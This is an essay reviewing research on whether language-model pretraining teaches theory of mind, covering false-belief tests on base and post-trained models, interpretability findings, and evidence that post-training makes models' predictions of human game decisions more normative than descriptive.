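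These texts state Anna's belief outright, so a model doesn't have to infer it. A second test did require inference. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. When Steele and colleagues switched which painter Carol saw, in 99% of cases Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about what she thinks. The word "thinks" cannot explain the change, because both versions of the question contain it. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed a test of this kind, often by naming whichever colour came last, while three with 7 billion passed it.

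Post-training changed the mechanism in one model family. In the base models, the part of the state that controlled answers about stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred ones, with at least 74% of its full effect. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B this fell to 47%. But the slot and the router existed before post-training, which supports both of Andreas's claims for base models, at least for beliefs about colours. Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict what Anna or Carol would do.

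### Whether the mechanism is about minds

A photograph can also be out of date. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three kinds of prompt. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane after she drives away. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is Python code that copies a list and then changes the original. Each kind also has a version in which the belief, photograph or copy is up to date.

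The researchers measured how much each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, affected the answers. Largely the same heads mattered for outdated beliefs as for outdated photographs and lists, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. The researchers could also change the model's answers about Alice by adding a signal computed from the other prompts. The signal from photographs worked slightly better than the one from beliefs, and the signal from code was about three-quarters as strong.

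So Qwen probably answers these questions about Alice largely with a general mechanism for noticing that a record no longer matches the world. Sahin and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, where one region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. They don't rule out that the model also has circuits specific to beliefs, and they used simple stories. They also didn't test whether the mechanism arose in pretraining.

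This result only partly supports Andreas's argument. Prediction seems to reward keeping someone's view separate from the facts. But the fourth premise is that prediction rewards inferring mental states, and a model can pass this kind of test with a much less specific ability, one that also applies to photographs, which have no desires or behaviour to predict.

### What text leaves out

Andreas acknowledges that the first three premises are simplifications. Some text has no particular intention behind it, some comes from automated processes, and the generative model leaves out emotion. The share of automated text has probably grown since 2022. K2-Horizon's pretraining data, for example, includes synthetic data.

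Even when a writer has clear intentions, the text may reveal little about them. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, point out that a model can learn grammar fairly directly from patterns in text, but that text carries less direct information about what speakers think or want. A reviewer who writes "Great kettle, boils fast" might be a happy customer or someone the manufacturer paid.

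If delighted reviewers and paid reviewers write the same things, a model cannot tell them apart, however much it trains. Similarly, a fourth type of author in the toy encyclopedia might believe the B propositions but write only A propositions for money, and their articles would be indistinguishable from A-type ones. In the formula for $p(U)$, different mixtures of beliefs, desires and intentions can sum to the same distribution of text.

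As a defender of Andreas's argument could point out, a model that predicts text only needs the distinctions between writers that affect their text. Pretraining therefore does not reward a model for separating people who write alike but act differently. A delighted customer and a paid reviewer might write the same review of a kettle, but the customer may well buy another kettle from the same company, and the reviewer may never have used one. Records of behaviour could reveal such differences.

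Other documents supply some of the missing information. Journalists write about fake reviews, and some people who have written them for money describe it on forums. A model trained on these documents may learn that some fraction of glowing reviews are paid for, and how such reviewers behave. It still couldn't determine whether the kettle's reviewer was paid, but if the documents give a fair idea of the fraction, it could estimate how many reviewers will buy again.

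### The objection from rare words

Another objection grants that mental states affect text and asks how much a model gains by inferring them. Few words in ordinary text depend on what someone falsely believes. Suppose, to invent a number, that it is one token in 10,000. A model that tracks the belief gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and a model that doesn't gives it 0.3. The gain on that token is large:

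$$\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.3 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the gain from tracking beliefs is only 0.00011 nats. A model that instead became slightly better at punctuation, gaining 0.01 nats on one token in ten, would improve its average by 0.001 nats, about nine times as much. Training might then favour many such small improvements over learning to track beliefs.

A measurement on a real model supports this. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that runs experiments on other models, and had it study Pythia-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters. The model was told, for instance, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asked what James believes. Switching off a single attention head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, but raised perplexity on general text only from 7.96 to 8.05.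 Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so the loss rose by $\ln(8.05/7.96) \approx 0.011$ nats, or about 0.5%.

This head may not be specific to beliefs. The right answer is already in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier words would help just as much. Either way, a developer who watched only the average loss would barely notice that the model had lost most of its ability to report what James thinks.

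Tokens that depend on a false belief can be rare and still appear many times in a large corpus. If they made up one token in 10,000, the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model would include about 1.5 billion of them, and each would push the weights towards tracking the belief. A model with limited capacity may learn more common patterns first, which would fit the finding of Steele and colleagues that their 7-billion-parameter models succeeded where the 3-billion-parameter ones failed. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) traces how the ability develops within a single pretraining run.

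A better reply, I think, would start from the general mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found.

If the same heads handle beliefs, photographs and Python lists, then they help the model predict every text in which a record goes out of date, and it need not learn them from text about false beliefs alone. Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Shauli Ravfogel and others that small models learn to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear together, so the distinction helps with prediction. Similarly, in the toy encyclopedia, an author's earlier assertions show what is likely to come next.

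Predicting dialogue may also reward modelling the speakers, because almost any dialogue calls for understanding what people mean beyond what they literally say. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 open models, both base and fine-tuned, on this skill and on theory of mind. Scores on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted the other skill better than scores on two general language tests did. This is consistent with the two abilities relying on shared mechanisms. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, and two language tests control for that only weakly.

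The objection also applies mainly to characters' beliefs. An author's own attitude can influence nearly every sentence, as in a product review, so inferring it improves a model's predictions much more.

These replies and the results on base models refute the claim that belief tracking is useful too rarely for pretraining to teach it, but they don't show that pretraining will make belief tracking reliable. A model's average loss can keep falling while its errors about beliefs remain, because those errors hardly affect the average.

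### Writing and acting

Andreas draws on a philosophical account of agency in which intentions lead to actions of all kinds, including utterances. A language model trains on the utterances, so the argument supports a conclusion about what people write. Extending that conclusion to their other actions requires a further step.

Models have often had difficulty with that step. Zhu and colleagues list scores for several post-trained models of the time on false-belief stories, with separate questions about what the character believes and what the character will do. GPT-3.5 got 69% of the belief questions right and 19% of the action questions. Claude 2 got 75% and 36%, and GPT-4 got 98% and 81%. A similar gap appears in models' own behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that correctly states what someone else thinks does not always act accordingly.

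There is some evidence that the two kinds of prediction share a basis. When Zhu and colleagues used the direction they had found with belief questions to steer models on action questions, accuracy on false-belief stories rose modestly, from 30% to 40% for Mistral and from 48% to 57% for DeepSeek. Besides opinions and conversation, pretraining text contains many reports of what people did, in news stories, diaries and court records, but such reports are selective.

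### What limits current models, according to Andreas

Andreas expects models to fail often, for three reasons. The first is that the training data doesn't label authors' mental states, so a model has to discover them itself, and nothing forces it to settle on the right ones. Researchers had the same difficulty learning sentence structure from raw text, and found that even a few dozen labelled sentences helped dramatically. Andreas suggests adding a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals, or at least the circumstances in which they wrote.

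This is a substantial concession that ordinary text may not be enough, but it isn't quite an argument for behaviour training. Notes on beliefs would give a model the reasons someone wrote what they did, whereas a record of behaviour contains only what the person did next, so the model would still have to infer why.

The second reason is that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models could process at once in 2022. Current models can process far more, but that helps only when somebody has written down enough about the person.

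The third concerns computation. Working out how someone will pursue a goal may require searching through many possible plans, and a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token. Andreas discusses letting models write out intermediate steps, but worries that these would use up space needed to describe the person. Chains of thought have since become standard, and longer inputs have made space less scarce. Larger models and longer reasoning are less able to make up for training data that lacks information about authors' minds.

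## What models can do before any further training

If predicting text rewards a model for tracking what people believe, base models should pass false-belief tests without further training. The best-known results come from post-trained models, so they are poor evidence for this prediction. Three studies from 2026 are more useful because they test open models whose base versions anyone can download.

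### Kosinski's claim and the altered stories

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, released the paper *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he found that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children do. He argued that the ability had emerged from language modelling. For a later version, published in 2024 under a more neutral title, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty tasks by hand so that models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do.

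Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, replied within weeks. He found many small changes that made GPT-3.5 fail a task it had just passed, such as making the bag of popcorn transparent. Ullman thought that a model that understood the principle would not fail because of changes that seem trivial to people. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reported similar failures in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

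Altered stories are harder for people too, and they can be unrepresentative. Sahin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Melanie Sclar and others generated stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things, then selected the ones that were hard for models. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these results show that the models have serious weak spots, but they can't show how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

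### How newer models do

Ullman's stories are online, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote 14 new ones on the same principles. In one of them, Jake puts toys into a shoebox himself, closes it and labels it "Nike shoes". A model got a full point for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself later. Four of the stories were much harder than the rest:

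| Model | Ten other stories | Four hard stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

In one of the hard stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked that wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he walked in. They suggest the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. The story's familiar form may also have prompted the usual answer, and four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

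De Haan and colleagues think that training models to reason makes them more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social reasoning. If so, pretraining accounts for much of the improvement since 2023. Their argument rests partly on an earlier study of other subjects, in which reinforcement learning mostly increased how often a base model gave correct answers it could already produce. They also cite Claude's behaviour with reasoning turned off. It first answered that Jake would expect Nike shoes because the label would override his memory, then changed its answer when asked why. But its second reply began "You're right to question this!", so the question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

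On harder tests, the models of late 2026 are still far from perfect. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) introduces 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind, which concerns nested beliefs. The researchers ran the models in September 2026, without extended thinking but with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought:

| Model | Chain of thought | HOPTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.4% | 71.2% |
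| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.1% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6% | 72.3% |

HOPTRACE, another procedure for answering the questions, brought all four models to about the same level, so the lower scores partly reflect how the researchers asked. These questions are also quite different from Ullman's, and a model could do badly on them but still answer correctly about transparent bags.

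GPT-5 has beaten people on at least one demanding test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act so that someone else would end up with a particular belief. When the belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for people and just under 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results cannot establish what models learn in pretraining, because the public versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are all post-trained, as were the models that Kosinski and Ullman argued about. When such a model passes a test, it may have learned the ability in pretraining, from instruction data that contained similar stories, or from the reinforcement learning used to train it to reason at length. Companies also rarely publish their training data, so it is almost impossible to check whether the data included the test.

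### A set of 192 stories

The three studies of open models all use stories that Sean Trott and others wrote for a 2023 experiment. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge because she thinks it would be better cooled. There are 12 scenarios like this, and the researchers varied four things about each:

- David either watches Marta move the wine or is out buying snacks.
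- The last sentence is either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- Either the garage or the fridge comes first in the story.
- Either the garage or the fridge is the last one mentioned before the final sentence.

Each scenario has 16 versions, making 192 stories in all. A model that always repeats the latest location, or always the first, gets half of them right. Comparing the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word suits base models, because they learned to continue text.

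In the 2023 experiment, 613 people each completed one story, and 82.7% of their answers were correct. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 83% for the false-belief stories alone.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also checked whether the stories were in the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which is public. They searched the post-training data for the exact text of all 192 stories and found no matches. The pretraining data was too large to search this way, so they set aside sources unlikely to contain the stories, such as code, Wikipedia and academic papers, and checked an index of the web pages that went into the rest. Seven entries led to the archive that holds the stories, but the crawler's saved copies of those pages did not include the stories.

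This is good evidence that the models did not memorise the test, although a sample story printed in a paper could have ended up in the training data. The models may still have learned the general pattern, because stories about Sally and Anne are common on the web and the 192 stories follow much the same plot.

### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models from five families on the stories, 20 of them base models. They checked whether each model's probabilities depended on what the character had seen, after controlling for the wording and the order of the locations. This was true of 14 models, and the effect was always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The most accurate models, at 74.5%, were 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, including the base version.

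Larger models did better, with a tenfold increase in parameters associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Once the researchers controlled for size, neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a significant difference. Rephrasing the stories as questions, to match the format used in post-training, raised the average for post-trained models only from 59.4% to 62% and did not help the best ones.

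Size is clearly not all that matters. If OLMo 2 kept gaining 8 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, it would reach human accuracy at about 130 billion. But Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and the best scored 73.4%. All seven, including three base models, were sensitive to what the character had seen, so some sensitivity to belief seems to be normal at that size before any post-training.

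Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models could account for how people answer. If a model's probabilities captured everything people respond to in the stories, also knowing whether David saw the move would not improve predictions of their answers. This information improved predictions for all 41 models. The best model explained about a quarter of the variation in people's answers from story to story.

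### What the word "thinks" does

Among the 17 models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, larger ones did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide. It was largely due to the word "thinks", which improved accuracy when the character had a false belief and reduced it when he had a true one.

The easiest way to judge whether a model uses what David saw is to compare how often it answers "garage", the old location, when he missed the move and when he watched it. "Garage" is correct only if he missed the move. A model whose answers don't depend on what he saw will give that answer equally often in both cases, however high its score is in one of them. The difference between the two rates therefore measures how much his knowledge affects the model's answer. People's 82.7% accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 65 percentage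 points.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, from which these differences follow:

| Ending and model size | False belief correct | True belief correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get", 1B | 25% | 77% | 2 |
| "goes to get", 7B | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| "goes to get", 13B | 54% | 90% | 44 |
| "goes to get", 32B | 83% | 75% | 58 |
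| "thinks", 1B | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| "thinks", 7B | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| "thinks", 13B | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| "thinks", 32B | 98% | 35% | 33 |

The 7-billion-parameter model looks perfect on true-belief stories that end with "goes to get", but only because it almost always names the place where the wine is. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers to the same stories depend on what David saw nearly as much as people's do. It is a base model, and those stories do not prompt it with the word "thinks". This result is the strongest evidence in the three studies that pretraining alone can teach a model to track beliefs.

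When the story ends with "thinks", both the 13-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models favour the old location whatever David saw. What David saw affects their answers less than it does when the story ends with "goes to get".

These figures depend somewhat on the method. The four results for the 13-billion-parameter model average 64%, while Trott and colleagues found that its base version scored around 74%, among their best results. The two teams calculated the probability of a word differently, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the last checkpoint of pretraining, before a further stage of training on specialised data.

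To see how the word affects a model internally, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took pairs of stories that differed only in the ending. They recorded the internal state of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained model, at the last token of each story and calculated the average difference within the pairs, which they call a "think" vector. They then added this vector to the model's internal state as it processed stories from a scenario they had left out of the calculation.

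In the middle layers, adding the vector to stories that end with "goes to get" had the same effect as the word "thinks", raising accuracy on false beliefs and lowering it on true ones. Subtracting it from stories that end with "thinks" did the reverse. So the model has something like a signal that a belief is about to differ from the facts, and this signal can change its answer even when the story stays the same. The experiment does not show where the signal came from, but "thinks" already changed the model's answers at the end of pretraining, so post-training did not create that effect.

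### When the ability appears during training

Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, on the same stories. They compared OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to models from an older family, Pythia, with up to 12 billion. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, and the Pythia models on about 300 billion.

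The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only towards the end of training. Doing better than chance therefore seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text. The two families also trained on different kinds of text, which might explain part of the difference in their results. But the larger OLMo 2 models were also at about chance early in training, which supports the explanation based on the amount of text.

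Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored above 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief task. With further training, its grammar scores held steady, while its scores on the stories kept fluctuating and got worse on false beliefs.

The hardest stories for these models are the false-belief ones that end with "goes to get". For most of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B was well below chance on them, averaging 30% across checkpoints, because it kept naming the place where the object actually was. It rose to just above chance near the end. At about the same time, its accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" suddenly fell. A greater tendency to name the object's old location would produce both changes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because by the end of pretraining the model's answers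 to the "goes to get" stories also depended strongly on what the character had seen.

### What post-training adds

Post-training markedly improved OLMo 2 13B's score on those hardest stories, while its already high score on false-belief stories with "thinks" barely changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models improved somewhat on false beliefs, mostly from supervised fine-tuning and from training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The 32-billion-parameter model improved least. It also became much worse on true beliefs, so post-training probably made it less sensitive to what the character saw.

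Across all 17 models, ordinary post-training slightly weakened the influence of "thinks", while training models to reason strengthened it. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more robust, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word directly, so their reasoning models could not write a chain of thought. Models trained to reason in writing may well give worse answers when they can't do so, which could explain the apparent contradiction.

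Size also matters more than post-training in a wider set of tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 22 collections of questions about theory of mind and 16 about pragmatic reasoning, the skill of working out what speakers mean. Post-trained models did better than base models, but going up one size class, for example from up to 8 billion parameters to up to 32 billion, improved results about twice as much. These results concern characters in stories, and post-training can affect the prediction of real people's choices quite differently.

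### Keeping track of the facts

To work out where David thinks the wine is, a reader has to know that he put it in the garage and that Marta moved it while he was out. Rivière and colleagues call the ability to report such facts situation modelling. To test it, they replaced the last sentence of each story with one about the facts, such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" or "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was".

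The order in which a model learns to track facts and beliefs is a check on its false-belief scores. If a model answered questions about David's belief correctly before it could say where the wine was, it would have to be using some shortcut. OLMo 2 13B mostly passed this check. It learned to report where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it before it improved on the false-belief stories, and it scored higher on these factual questions than on the false-belief ones. This is only weak support for real belief tracking, though, because any learner tends to master easy questions before hard ones, even when learning the easy ones doesn't help with the hard ones.

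Some of the model's other answers are hard to reconcile with a coherent picture of the story. It was best at reporting David's beliefs, and his false belief depends on his having put the wine in the garage. Yet the model could not reliably identify who had originally put it there. It tended to name Marta throughout training, and rewording the question made no difference.

The most damaging result is that OLMo 2 13B still favoured the garage when the last sentence was "Marta thinks the wine is in the", even though Marta moved the wine herself and always knows where it is. The model was also more likely to name the garage when David had missed the move, although what he saw does not affect what she knows. It seems to have detected that someone in the story had a false belief without firmly linking that belief to the right person.

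A larger model might not make this mistake. Qwen2.5-7B, which is smaller than OLMo 2 13B, almost always changed its answer about what Carol thinks when Steele and colleagues switched which painter she had watched. But Carol's story is short and does not resemble the famous test. The familiar plot of the stories about David and Marta may contribute to the model's mistake.

Poor tracking of facts can also explain many errors by stronger, post-trained models on longer stories. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, took over part of the work for them. A model first turned the story into a starting situation and a list of actions in a formal language. An ordinary program then carried out the actions one by one, ignored any that were impossible, and recorded the situation after each step. Finally the model answered the question with this record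 in front of it. The table compares this with a normal chain of thought on three tests, two about people's actions and conversations in a household and one about conversations that some of the speakers miss part of:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61% → 88% | 69% → 91% | 83% |
| MuMa-ToM | 42% → 89% | 59% → 89% | 94% |
| FanToM | 45% → 79% | 41% → 79% | 88% |

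Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail these tests mostly because they lose track of events, and less because they reason badly about beliefs. But the record includes what each character has seen and heard, so it already contains some of the reasoning about beliefs. On MMToM-QA, the biggest gains came on questions about what a person was trying to do. GPT-4o's accuracy on those rose from 44% to 86%, while on questions about beliefs it rose only from 85% to 91%. The researchers examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors and found that 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record. In one, Karen sees some chips in the microwave and leaves them there, and the model concludes that she was looking for chips.

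### Shared machinery for minds and meaning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models with good theory of mind also tend to be good at pragmatic reasoning, but general ability could explain both. They therefore examined 20 of the models to see whether the two skills rely on the same parts of the network. They identified units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose values differed between stories about minds and similar stories without them, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They then set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero and ran the tests again.

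Scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, and fell further than when the researchers removed the same number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story. Scores on grammar and simple inference showed no clear decline. This supports the idea that models use some of the same parts to understand characters and speakers, as one might expect if both abilities come from predicting what people write.

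The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The researchers estimated that removing the control units caused about three-quarters as much damage as removing the units that responded to minds. They also predicted that pragmatic reasoning would suffer more than performance on the general language tests, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. The units they selected using stories about irony and deceit should have mattered most for pragmatic reasoning, but they mattered no more than the control units.

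Removing the units also made the models worse at a task that only required keeping track of objects. The ability to follow a situation may therefore be at least part of what the two skills share. This fits the results on situation modelling and Sahin and colleagues' finding that a model can treat false beliefs much like outdated photographs.

### Partial competence or a verbal shortcut

The word "thinks" cannot by itself explain the larger base models' results, because their answers depend on what David saw even when the word is absent. The word "watches" might still help them. The true-belief stories say that David "watches" the move, and a model could learn to link that word with the new location without representing anything about David. OLMo 2 13B's mistakes about Marta suggest that it partly relies on a cue like this. It probably has some real ability to track beliefs, which cues like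 "watches" and "thinks" sometimes support and sometimes override.

The influence of "thinks" is also partly reasonable. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there, so saying that he *thinks* so hints that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that people, too, named the old location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". The effect on people was about the same size as the average effect across the 41 models. It was stronger in larger models, so "thinks" probably influences the largest ones more than it influences people.

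An author who writes "David thinks the wine is in the" is often about to reveal a mistake, so a model trained to predict the next word has good reason to predict one. By Andreas's argument, pretraining should reward this kind of inference about writers. In these stories it leads the model to the wrong answer about David, because the researchers used "thinks" equally often for true and false beliefs, which ordinary writers don't do. Pretraining directly rewards only predicting what an author will write, which is a different task from tracking what a character believes.

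People differ from the models mainly in how much weight they give to what the character saw. They also learn from far less text, since the OLMo 2 models needed vastly more than anyone encounters in a lifetime to perform as well as they did. Trott and colleagues suggest that people may also draw on social interaction, experience of the physical world or innate abilities. Rivière and colleagues conclude that text was not enough to produce robust reasoning about beliefs in the models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. But in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for "goes to get", the influence of what the character saw was still growing between 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably many times larger.

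## How post-training changes the prediction of people

Post-training improved some models' answers to questions about false-belief stories, but each of those questions has one right answer. Predicting what people will do usually means predicting a range of responses, some of them foolish or spiteful, and how common each one is. Ordinary post-training does not reward a model for predicting this accurately.

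In a common form of post-training, a second model that has learned which of two answers people prefer provides the scores for reinforcement learning. People tend to prefer answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible, so a model trained this way may come to expect people to act that way too. Its predictions would then be normative (about how people ought to act), but a forecaster needs descriptive ones (about how they do act).

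Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, explain the shift with a formula. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point during reinforcement learning. If training fully succeeds under that penalty, the new probability of an output $x$ is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting model's probability, $r(x)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

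In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that 70% of people defect after their partner has defected, and that a base model predicts this rate exactly. If cooperating scores $2\beta$ higher than defecting, post-training raises the model's odds of cooperation by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 0.43 to 3.2. The model then gives cooperation a probability of 76%, although only 30% of people cooperate.

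The example assumes that the scores apply to predictions about players, but in practice they apply to answers for users. The preference for cooperation would therefore have to carry over from the model's answers to its predictions about people, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Predicting 10,050 decisions

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

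- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value each round. The person accepts or rejects.
- **Persuasion** (3,180): over 20 rounds, a seller recommends products and profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. The person decides whether to buy.
- **Negotiation** (1,182): a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The person can accept, reject or deal with somebody else.
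- **Repeated matrix games** (3,900): the person plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

Each prompt contained the rules and the game so far, and ended with an unfinished data record, `{"decision": "`, so that the next token should be the decision. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, its predicted probability of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works the same way for base and post-trained models.

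The researchers then correlated these probabilities with what people did, and counted how often each kind of model had the higher correlation. They left out comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision tokens, or in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3.

| Game | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
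| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

In this comparison, the base models read plain text and the post-trained models read the chat format that their developers had trained them on. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both read plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both read the chat format, so the format cannot explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a participant had decided, or to imagine a selfish or emotional player, did not help either. Across ten such wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

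These counts show the direction of the effect much better than its size. For Qwen3-14B, the base model's correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 in bargaining, and the post-trained model's was 0.04. In the matrix games, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.44, but each result counts as one win for the base model. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median advantage was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the matrix games. The filters also increased the ratio of base-model wins to losses. Without them, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100. The 120 pairs are also not independent tests, since 32 are Qwen models and all 120 predicted the same decisions.

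Even the base models predicted individual decisions only moderately well. None reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because a model that predicts 10% whenever the true probability is 40%, and 20% whenever it is 80%, would have a perfect correlation of 1.

### Where post-trained models did better

The advantage reversed in two simpler settings. In 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions in all, post-trained models won 57 to 14 and came out ahead in all 12 types of game. In 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1), they won 62 to 28.

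In one-shot games, people's choices are fairly close to what game theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and found that it correlated with people's choices at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Assuming that people follow the theory therefore predicts their choices fairly well in these games. The games are also standard textbook examples, which post-training may have taught the models to solve.

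The one-shot result is less certain than the others because the paper is inconsistent. In its list of individual results, every model's correlation with people's one-shot choices is within 0.16 of zero, so the 0.3 rule should have excluded all the pairs. The list may be wrong, since models whose predictions followed the equilibrium should also have matched people to some extent. The lottery result has exceptions, as the base model predicted people's lottery choices better in all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion parameters or more.

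A similar reversal appears within the repeated games, where the people and models stay the same throughout. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though these margins could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

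### History, retaliation and trust

In the first round, a player can respond only to the rules and the opening offer. In later rounds, they may want to punish a stingy offer, return a favour or stop believing a seller who has lied. Shapira and colleagues suggest that base models predict these responses better than post-trained models do because people often describe them in writing, but post-training raters would rarely endorse them.

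The persuasion game offers some support for this in the case of trust. Base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew whether each product was good, but only 32 to 14 when the seller didn't. A bad product is evidence of dishonesty only if the seller knew it was bad, so a buyer's past experience matters more for trust when the seller knows the quality.

But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not check whether base models expected more defection after a betrayal or more rejections after an insulting offer. Later rounds also have longer prompts and less familiar situations, and either could put post-trained models at a disadvantage even if they had no bias towards good behaviour. An experiment could separate these explanations by holding the length of a game's history fixed and varying only whether the opponent had behaved badly.

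The people in these experiments were also playing against language models. Players in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games were not told this, and players in the matrix games knew only that their opponent might be artificial. Their reactions were real, but language models may bargain and betray in unusual ways, so the game histories may not be typical of games between people.

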